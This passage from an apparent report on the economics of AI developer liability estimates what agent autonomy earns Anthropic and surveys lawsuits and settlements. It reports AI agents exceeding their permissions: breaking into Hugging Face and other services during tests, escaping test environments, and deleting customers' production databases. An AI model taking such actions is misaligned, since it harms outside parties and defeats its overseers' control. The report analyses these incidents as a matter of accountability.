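Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $79.4 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The total is about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since September, compared with $100 billion for the hypothetical developer in the judgment-proof example.

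Suppliers have a claim on much of that money. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About half falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements without fixed amounts. Customers have committed far less to Anthropic, whose contracted revenue not yet earned was $13.8 billion at the end of September. If a disaster bankrupted the company, its victims would generally have to share what was left with these suppliers and other creditors.

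News reports gave two different valuations of Anthropic at the same listing price. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) counts about 13.2 billion shares outstanding, which makes the company worth $1.1 trillion at $83. Including employee stock options, unvested stock awards and shares reserved for future grants raises the count to about 18.1 billion and the valuation to $1.5 trillion. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, this larger count gives the $1.75 trillion valuation reported in Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

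By 3 December, Anthropic's share price had reached $122.18, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the market value at roughly $1.63 trillion. That figure is based on shares outstanding, so the comparable value at listing is $1.1 trillion rather than $1.5 trillion. On the wider share count, the company would be worth about $2.2 trillion.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and its figures are unaudited. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion. In May the newspaper reported that Anthropic, with a run rate of $47 billion, had overtaken OpenAI in both valuation and reported revenue. Both companies were losing money at the time. Anthropic's third quarter was weak relative to OpenAI's in thezvi's judgment, so the order may have changed since.

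OpenAI might also lose a smaller share of its revenue than Anthropic would by giving up agents. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Sacra, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses. Many of ChatGPT's users presumably want answers and would notice little difference if it stopped acting on its own. Any estimate of what OpenAI earns from autonomy would be a guess without a breakdown of its revenue, so the estimate below covers only Anthropic.

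### How an agent earns more than an assistant

Agents earn more mainly because they use more tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If a programmer asks it one question with 5,000 tokens of code attached and gets a 1,000-token reply, Anthropic charges 4 cents. If the programmer instead hands over the whole task, and the agent takes 100 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each, the charge is $22 before discounts for text the model has already read. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the same effect across the whole business, as more customers run more agents through more steps.

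Claude enterprise users who do not code bring in much less, under $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. At that price, Anthropic would need more than 90 million of them to match its October run rate. Some of these users also delegate whole tasks, so using Claude purely as a tool probably brings in even less.

Revenue for individual agent products is harder to find. The investment site InterCapital puts the run rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. The second figure is about 13 percent of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue. It is now out of date, and even in February it didn't cover all of Anthropic's revenue from agents, because other companies build agents on Anthropic's models and pay for the tokens. One of these agents is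 Cursor, which was running a Claude model when it deleted PocketOS's database. There is no reliable revenue figure for Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent.

The boundary between chat products and agents is also disappearing. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chat product with Cowork, its agent for office work, so that users no longer choose a separate interface to delegate a task. The same subscription may now cover a few questions one day and hours of unsupervised work the next.

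### From revenue to the incremental value of autonomy

The estimate starts with a year's revenue, takes the share that agents bring in, and subtracts what customers would still pay for a tool-like substitute. It then multiplies the remainder by the margin, which here means the share of each dollar of lost revenue that lower costs would not offset. Only the revenue comes from the accounts. The other inputs are assumptions, and the three cases show how much the estimate depends on them.

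| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $68 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion |
| Share that agents bring in (assumed) | 40% | 66% | 85% |
| Revenue from agents | $27 billion | $53 billion | $69 billion |
| Part a tool-like substitute would keep (assumed) | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Revenue lost without agents | $11 billion | $32 billion | $55 billion |
| Margin on the lost revenue (assumed) | 40% | 55% | 75% |
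| Incremental value of autonomy per year | $4 billion | $18 billion | $41 billion |

The low case uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, in case October was an unusually good month. The other two cases use the run rate at the end of October.

The low case treats half of usage-based revenue and no subscription revenue as agentic. The middle case uses three quarters and one third, and the high case uses nine tenths and two thirds. Even the low estimate is about three times what Claude Code alone earned early in the year. That seems reasonable given how many agents run on Anthropic's models under other names, but no published figure confirms it.

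The least certain input is how much customers would pay for the substitute, a coding system that only proposes commands. They would certainly pay something, but a person can approve only so many steps in a day, which limits the tokens the system uses. Anthropic's prices are weak evidence of how much less they would pay. A light individual plan costs $20 a month and the heavier ones cost $100 or $200, so a customer who dropped from heavy to light use would pay a fifth or a tenth as much. All these plans include agents, though, so the price difference reflects the amount of use and is only indirectly related to autonomy.

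The margin depends on which costs would disappear with the lost revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter, leaving 42 percent. The low case assumes that all of that computing cost, and a little of the other costs, would fall in proportion to revenue. But some of the computing is used to train new models, which a developer of tool-like systems would still need to do. The middle case therefore assumes that about three quarters of the computing cost would fall with revenue, and the high case assumes less than half.

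There are two reasons to use a lower margin. Anthropic describes its agent products as more compute-intensive than the rest. It also blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which it could presumably drop first if demand fell. If every cost, including staff and research, shrank in proportion to revenue, the right margin would be the adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, and the low estimate would fall to about $1.6 billion. On the unadjusted result, agents would have no profit to lose this year. Neither calculation fits a company that gives up one kind of product and keeps the rest, because it would still need most of its researchers and much of its computing.

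On these figures, Anthropic would gain financially from giving up agents only if autonomy added more than about $18 billion a year to its expected liability in the middle case, or $4 billion in the low case. A 1 percent yearly chance of having to pay out all $237 billion would add $2.4 billion, less than either threshold. A ruinous judgment could also wipe out the owners' shares, worth $1.63 trillion. A 1 percent yearly chance of that is an expected loss to them of about $16 billion a year, close to the $18 billion threshold. As in the judgment-proof example, the choice might change if a disaster were more likely, but not if it were only larger.

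### How well the estimate holds up

Competition could raise the middle figure. The table assumes that customers accept the tool-like substitute, but many would switch if OpenAI and Google still sold agents. If Anthropic kept none of its agent revenue, the middle figure would rise from $18 billion to $29 billion. A liability rule that applied equally to every developer would have less of this effect, because customers would have nowhere else to get an agent. A liability burden that persuaded the whole industry to give up agents could therefore fail to persuade a company that faced it alone.

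Fixed computing contracts raise the figure too. In the middle case, giving up agents would cut Anthropic's yearly revenue from $81 billion to $49 billion, well below the $70.7 billion it owes its suppliers over the year to September 2027. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can leave a lease with SpaceX from 2027 at 90 days' notice. But according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted by thezvi, it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic could cut none of its costs, it would be worse off by the full $32 billion of lost revenue. It could reduce the loss by renting out spare capacity or using it for training. The contracts will eventually expire, but for the next few years they make Anthropic harder to deter than it was before it signed them.

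Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. If that is right, revenue from tool-like systems would have to grow enormously to support the company alone. The article also raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation, in which case even agents may not bring in enough revenue.

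Share prices suggest a much higher value than this year's revenue does. In the middle case, about 40 percent of revenue depends on autonomy. If the same share of Anthropic's market value did, investors would be paying about $645 billion for autonomy. At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, that equals roughly $65 billion a year, which is more than the high estimate. The difference reflects investors' expectations of growth. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* cites an analysis in which the share price is justified only if revenue reaches about $1 trillion a year within a decade.

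Such a bet is a poor measure of what autonomy earns. Between 25 November and 3 December the shares rose from a low of $73.85 to $122.18. This added about $640 billion to Anthropic's market value in eight days, as much as the whole amount just attributed to autonomy. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that, before the listing, some investors had lowered their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Still, the share price may be a better guide to the decisions of managers who believe in the growth.

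Revenue also depends on whether customers gain enough to keep paying. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, which shows strong demand but not how much they benefited. Sacra mentions a report that the consultancy PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, though PwC sells services built on Claude and has reason to advertise such results. But Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost. Customers who pay by usage can cut back at any time, and many have no long-term contract.

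Agents could become more useful to customers while earning Anthropic less. The company says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with its predecessor, and estimates that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If rivals force further cuts, more of the value of autonomy will go to customers and less will be left to offset liability costs. So far, growth has outweighed the price cuts. The run rate grew by $10 billion in October, which on the middle assumptions raised the incremental value by about $2.2 billion a year.

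The estimate leaves out the value of agents to Anthropic itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April 2026 the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Customer prices probably overstate this benefit, because the company might not buy as much at those prices. Anthropic could keep this part of the value by using agents internally while selling only tool-like systems, but it would also keep the liability for anything those agents did to outsiders.

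Adding guards would cost far less than giving up agents. If confirmations and narrower permissions drove away a tenth of agent revenue, Anthropic would lose about $5 billion in sales and $3 billion in profit a year in the middle case, compared with $18 billion if it gave up agents altogether. The tenth is an assumption, but the accounts contain one figure of a similar kind. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Cutting off all of them would cost it a small part of what it would lose by selling no agents.

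## What AI and social media companies have paid in court, and what is pending

The amounts technology companies have already paid for harm give a rough idea of whether liability could reach about $18 billion a year, the level above which Anthropic would do better without agents in the middle case. The comparison is loose because the payments so far arose from training data, chatbots and social media feeds, and none concerned an autonomous agent.

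### Payments and awards so far

| Date | Payer and claim | Amount | Payer's annual revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic: copying of books | $1.5 billion (settlement) | $4.59 billion (2025) | 33% |
| Early 2026 | Character.AI and Google: suicide and self-harm by teenage users | Not public (settlements) | About $64 million (Character.AI, August 2026 times twelve) | Unknown |
| 2026 | Meta and YouTube: one user's addiction | $6 million (jury verdict) | $201 billion (Meta, 2025) | 0.003% |
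| 2026 | Meta: New Mexico's case over young users | $942 million (court awards) | $201 billion (2025) | 0.5% |
| August 2026 | Meta: claims by nearly all other states | $12.7 billion to $18 billion over ten years (settlement) | $201 billion (2025) | 6% to 9% in total, 0.6% to 0.9% a year |

The ratio for the $6 million verdict assumes that Meta pays all of it, although the jury also found YouTube liable. Appeals could still change the verdict and the New Mexico awards.

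The table doesn't include OpenAI. Parents have sued both OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But neither The Indian Express nor Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report from 13 November, mentions a judgment or settlement in any of the ChatGPT cases.

### Anthropic and the pirated books

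*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors and book publishers as the largest copyright settlement in history. The payment was about a third of the company's 2025 revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that amount every eight days. Growth like this weakens deterrence, because a company can expect a future payment to be small compared with what it will earn by then. It weakens deterrence less for agents if the harm they cause grows with sales.

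The payment was high in large part because copyright law lets a court award a fixed sum for each infringed work, even if the owner cannot show a loss. Anthropic had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries, so a modest sum per book added up to a very large total. By contrast, if an agent causes a firm to lose its database, the firm usually has to prove how much money it lost.

Under the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to change its products. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic could keep building the same models from books it had paid for. Music publishers and news organizations now want payments too.

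### What caused Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the company in the *Garcia* case, runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle lawsuits by families in several states, including Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). On 12 October, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or sale.

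Character.AI seems to have gone bankrupt because its service cost more to run than it earned. This explanation fits the accounts in the court papers and is simpler than one based on liability. The order of events does suggest that liability was the cause, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

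Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay in the first eight months of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* (2026), which cites 404 Media's reading of the papers. Monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026). Computing and pay averaged about $9.5 million a month, over $4 million more than that peak, so the company would have been losing money even without legal costs. That gap is about half of the reported monthly loss of $8 million to $9 million. The rest may include legal costs, but no published figure separates them.

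Character.AI's losses also began before the settlements. In late 2024 the company was spending $13.8 million a month on computing, nearly twice as much as in 2026. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reported in 2025 that Character.AI had always struggled to generate revenue.

Lawsuits probably made the company harder to rescue. It approached 28 potential partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable. Investors may have stayed away because of the claims, or because each active user brought in 44 cents a month and cost 58 cents in computing. Liability was at most a contributing cause, and nobody has measured how much it mattered.

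The bankruptcy is better evidence of what happens to claimants when a defendant has little money. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it, including state investigations and private suits. It listed assets of only $50 million to $100 million. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and separately plans to pay $60 million a year to 66 of the company's employees. Creditors can share the licence fee, but they have no claim on what Disney pays the staff. An AI company can lose much of its value when its researchers leave, before anyone collects a judgment.

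Character.AI had also barred users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, according to *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026), which removed the app's main function for them. Of all the changes in these cases, this comes closest to replacing an agent with a tool-like system, although the company kept the full product for adults. A developer could similarly offer only tool-like systems for hospital work, for example, while still selling coding agents.

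Disney had earlier sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. The company removed them, but Disney won no money.

### Meta's payments to the states

The states' case against Meta is the largest recent example of a rich technology company paying for harm to many people. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The settlement ended a federal trial that was in its second week.

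*Meta's $18 billion social media settlement* (Mekelburg) reports that Meta promised $12.7 billion in instalments over ten years. Meta will pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make comparable payments and, together with Snap, adopt similar limits for teenagers. The package also includes $459 million for privacy claims unrelated to addiction, which concern Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data.

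Spreading the payments out reduces their cost. If Meta pays the $12.7 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, the payments are worth about $7.8 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate, or two weeks of its 2025 revenue. Meta's shares closed about 1 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Investors evidently did not regard the deal as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons.

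Meta had already lost twice in court that year. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) describes a Los Angeles jury's award of $6 million to one user, known as KGM, against Meta and YouTube. The case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Meta takes in that amount in about 16 minutes, but a thousand such verdicts would total $6 billion. In New Mexico, a judge imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for thousands of violations and later awarded another $567 million. Meta still faces suits by individuals and school districts, and a court must approve its settlement with the states.

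Under the settlement, Meta will limit young users to two hours a day, unless a parent lets them lift the limit, and will restrict notifications. The New Mexico court ordered further changes, including a monthly limit of 90 hours for users under 18 and restrictions on AI chatbots. Adults can use Facebook and Instagram as before, while teenagers keep a more restricted version, which is the counterpart of a guarded agent.

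The $5.3 billion condition fits the earlier point about competition, because time limits cost Meta less if teenagers cannot switch to TikTok. An AI developer might likewise accept expensive safeguards more readily if the same deal bound its rivals.

### The suits over agents

Four sets of lawsuits now ask courts to restrain AI development, partly or wholly because of what agents have done.

| Plaintiff and date | Defendant | Order sought | Money sought |
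|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026, with a motion in September | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval; no ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Up to $10,000 per violation; treble and punitive damages |
| LASST, September 2026 | OpenAI | No access by agents to outsiders' computers without permission; changes to unsafe development practices | None reported |
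| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values | Financial penalties |
| Several nonprofits, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | No further development of the most advanced models | None reported |

The case most directly about an agent's actions is a lawsuit against OpenAI by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). LASST sued after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test in July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal theory. California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a system without permission. Another California law, in force since January, bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused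 the harm".

The second law helps LASST attribute the break-in to OpenAI, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its strongest argument may be its allegation that OpenAI switched off safety filters for the test and then supervised the agents poorly. If a court agreed that this showed knowledge, developers would have a strong reason to isolate and monitor their tests, but they could still sell agents.

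Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes that Hugging Face, the direct victim, is not part of the suit. LASST bases its right to sue on the resources it had to divert to educating regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. But LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can win court orders and sometimes the return of money under that law, but not damages, so even a complete victory would not show what a company owes for a break-in of this kind. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

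Florida does ask for money from OpenAI, mostly over ChatGPT's conversations with users. The Florida Attorney General (2026) filed the complaint on 1 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. It accuses OpenAI of hiding the dangers of ChatGPT, including encouragement of self-harm and violence. The state raised the issue of the agents on 28 September, in a motion for a temporary injunction that would apply until the trial ends. The motion is part of the same suit, although National Law Review (2026) describes it as a second one.

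The penalties in Florida's suit could be large because they depend on the number of violations. A million violations at the maximum of $10,000 each would cost $10 billion, although a court could count fewer violations or impose less for each. New Mexico's $375 million penalty was calculated in a similar way. Neither calculation requires the state to add up what individual victims lost.

Florida's complaint also supports both sides of the disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan over whether courts will question the decision to build a product at all. Florida argues that OpenAI could have removed the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot", which is a demand for a safer version of the same product. It also argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit to ordinary consumers. A court that accepted this second argument would be close to holding that OpenAI should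 not have sold ChatGPT in its present form, however carefully it had built it. The first argument requires a much less sweeping ruling and is more likely to succeed.

The nonprofits that sued on 12 November, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are asking for more than the other plaintiffs. They want a court in San Francisco to stop five developers from building more advanced models. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public at large. Their complaint cites incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites.

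These plaintiffs rely heavily on the developers' own warnings. Florida's motion quotes a speech Altman gave to the UN Security Council five days earlier, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). The nonprofits cite Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to press for less candour, because a public warning helps prove that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan describes a similar incentive involving private test records, which give developers a reason not to look for problems. A developer could also use its warnings in its defence, by arguing that it spoke openly about the risks and worked hard to reduce them.

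No court appears to have awarded damages for an AI agent's actions. Legal experts told the *New York Times* in early October that courts had mostly not yet dealt with the problem, and the November report in Claims Journal mentions no such award. Florida's motion was still pending then. The nearest precedents may be verdicts over driving automation, such as the Miami verdict against Tesla. Investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general could also lead to fines or settlements without a private lawsuit.

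### What an injunction could cost

A developer can pay damages and keep selling the product. If a court issues an injunction, however, the developer normally has to stop the forbidden conduct, even if it is profitable, because defying the order risks escalating fines and other sanctions for contempt of court.

An order to suspend its agents could cost an AI company more than any payment in the table. In the middle case, a one-month suspension would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion, as much as the copyright settlement. A one-year suspension would cost it more than Meta has firmly promised to pay the states over a decade.

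None of the suits seeks that order, however. LASST's would let OpenAI keep selling agents that stay within their permissions, so it effectively demands safeguards. Florida's would require outside approval for every new model, autonomous or not. The nonprofits want a halt to advanced models altogether, which would also affect future tool-like systems. A developer could not avoid either of the last two restrictions by giving up autonomous agents, and it could presumably keep selling the agents it already had.

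The broad orders also seem less likely than the narrow one. Judges regularly forbid unauthorized access to computers but have much less experience supervising research, and a Florida circuit court may hesitate to control what a California company develops. Florida argues that it needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, without separately proving irreparable harm, because a state statute authorizes the injunction. Even if the judge accepts this argument, the court could grant the limits for minors and refuse those on new models.

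A plaintiff can also give up a request for an injunction in exchange for other terms, so the threat of an order can change a product even if no court issues one. Meta agreed to pay money and make design changes, and OpenAI might accept outside testing to end Florida's case.

### How well past payments predict agent claims

The ratios in the table imply very different liability costs for Anthropic. If it paid 0.9 percent of revenue, the most Meta will pay in any year, liability would cost it about $0.7 billion a year at its October run rate, well below even the low estimate of what autonomy earns, $4 billion. If it paid a third of its revenue every year, as it did once to settle the book copyright claims, the cost would be $27 billion, more than the middle estimate. The lower ratio is the more plausible guide to a recurring cost, because the copyright payment settled claims over past copying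 at a company that was still small. But Meta's ratio reflects one set of claims against one company, and a developer whose agents kept causing harm could face several at once.

The absence of awards over agents is also weak evidence, because lawsuits take years. The states sued Meta in 2023, settled in 2026 and will receive the last instalments around 2036. Most publicly known agent incidents are from 2026, so a victim who sued at once and moved at the same pace would settle in about 2029. Delay also makes liability cheaper. If a developer settles three years after the complaint and then pays in ten equal yearly instalments, each dollar of the settlement costs it about 46 cents at the time of the complaint, again at a discount rate of 10 percent.

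The publicly known payments are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies are more likely to settle the cases they expect to lose, and they often keep the terms secret, as Character.AI and Google did. Claims that victims drop or never bring result in no payment, so an average of the published amounts would exaggerate what a typical claim is worth. It would also miss any large payment that a developer didn't disclose, such as one to a business customer whose data an agent had erased.

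Agent claims may also be harder to combine. Millions of teenagers used the same Instagram features, so states could describe one design and one kind of injury. Harm from agents has so far varied more, with a deleted database at one firm and a break-in at another, each involving different permissions and mistakes by the people in charge. Courts would have to examine many of these cases separately, and some victims would not find a lawsuit worth the cost. But a flaw in a widely used model could cause the same damage at thousands of companies in a week. The victims could then sue together, and a state could seek a penalty for each violation.

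## Losses caused by agents and how much of them becomes payable

A flaw that damages thousands of companies in a week is still hypothetical. The harm agents have done so far is smaller, and nobody has measured it well because victims have published hardly any figures. Developers would pay for only part of it, because a victim has to notice the loss, trace it to an agent and prove fault, and even then the law or a contract may bar the claim.

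### What the incidents cost

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses.

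The only dollar estimate is for OpenAI's own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of processor time on it, which three infrastructure experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Some or all of that may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The amount Delangue requested is poor evidence of what the break-in cost.

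OpenAI also found that its agents had breached four other services in the same incident. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three unrelated cases, as Forlini notes. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had entered the three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. No loss figure is public for any of these seven victims.

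The harm is even harder to price when the data belongs to a government. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). National Law Review reports that Florida cites the hack of an Australian government site containing health information in its motion. Again, there is no public loss figure, and much of the harm may be the exposure of private records.

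Companies have lost data after giving agents access to it. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that PocketOS's most recent restore point after the deletion was months old, and that the firm could not fully recover the data added since then. Live Science reports that some rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS's founder said he had contacted lawyers, but named no sum. There is no reliable loss figure for the 2025 Replit deletion either. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season and months of work.

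That makes about a dozen incidents. If each had cost its victim $10 million, which is probably far too high an estimate for a small software company, the total would be about $120 million. Even if developers had paid all of it in one year, that would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's $18 billion threshold in the middle case. Unreported incidents could add a great deal to the total, but victims cannot claim for incidents they don't know about.

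### Noticing the harm and tracing it

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first contacted the company on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data. For a time, neither company knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had its own AI tools to analyse the attack. A hospital or a small retailer without such tools might have missed it or blamed human criminals.

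Outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, its complaint said the company had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, according to SGGP. A detection rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because OpenAI reported the cases itself and many may have harmed nobody outside the company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted summaries. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get the details, a small company is unlikely to get more before it sues.

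Customers have less trouble identifying the agent that caused a loss. PocketOS knew within hours which agent had erased its database because it had deployed the agent itself.

### Proving fault and causation

Most victims will probably have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Victims would then have to show that the developer's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards fell short, and the industry has few settled standards for judging these.

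Hugging Face would have had better evidence than most claimants. OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI would also have had trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable, because two years earlier van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical model whose computer worm escapes from a test and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable.

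CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI has publicly answered California by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. That could help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but OpenAI is also conceding that the whole industry knew about the risk.

A victim can sometimes prove fault without access to the developer's records. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted in Axios, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from the event alone. The same inference seems reasonable when an agent enters a stranger's server without permission. It is weaker when an agent makes a bad change to a database that a customer allowed it to change, because the developer can point to the permission.

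### Losses that are only financial

A victim who has proved fault may still lose the case because of the rule on pure economic loss. The classic American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for about two weeks. The Supreme Court denied the charterer recovery from the dock because the propeller belonged to someone else.

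The rental firms that use PocketOS are in much the same position as the charterer. They lost business because they could not use the erased records, which were on PocketOS's systems. If courts treat data as property, PocketOS might be able to claim for the erasure while the rental firms still recover nothing from the developer.

The rule exists partly because financial losses spread widely. One damaged system can delay thousands of firms, and each delay causes others. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. The largest losses caused by a widely used agent could therefore be the kind that courts are most reluctant to compensate.

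### Caps and indemnities

Customers can sue under their contracts, so the rule on pure economic loss matters less to them. But commercial software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, often at the fees for the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent under such a cap, and the agent destroys data worth $2 million. The company can recover at most $60,000, or 3 percent of its loss, even if the developer was clearly careless.

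A liability cap limits only the claims of the customer who agreed to it. If an agent caused the same $2 million loss by damaging a stranger's equipment, the stranger could sue for all of it. Hugging Face did have one contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI was the customer, so any cap in it would presumably protect Hugging Face.

Developers can still pass on some of what they owe to strangers through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover what another has to pay. If a deployer has indemnified the developer and the deployer's agent injures a stranger, the stranger can still collect from the developer, which then claims the money from the deployer. The indemnity is worth little if the deployer is a start-up with no money. It also doesn't help when the developer causes the harm in its own tests, as in the Hugging Face case, because no deployer is involved.

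Courts in many states refuse to enforce liability caps if the seller was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in ordinary negligence. A customer with a large loss therefore has good reason to argue that the developer was grossly negligent.

### Shared fault

The PocketOS deletion had several causes besides the agent's mistake. Techzine describes an access credential meant for a limited task but allowing much more, a cloud host that did not require confirmation, and backups stored in the same place as the original data.

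Most American states reduce a victim's award by the victim's own share of the fault. Suppose a jury puts a loss at $200,000 and assigns 40 percent of the fault to the victim, 25 percent to the host, 20 percent to the agent's vendor and 15 percent to the developer of the model. The victim can recover $120,000, and the developer owes $30,000 of that if each defendant pays only its own share. Some states let the victim collect the full $120,000 from any one defendant, so the developer could have to pay all of it and then try to recover $90,000 from the other two. This gives victims a reason to sue a rich developer even when it was only slightly at fault.

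### Victims who do not sue

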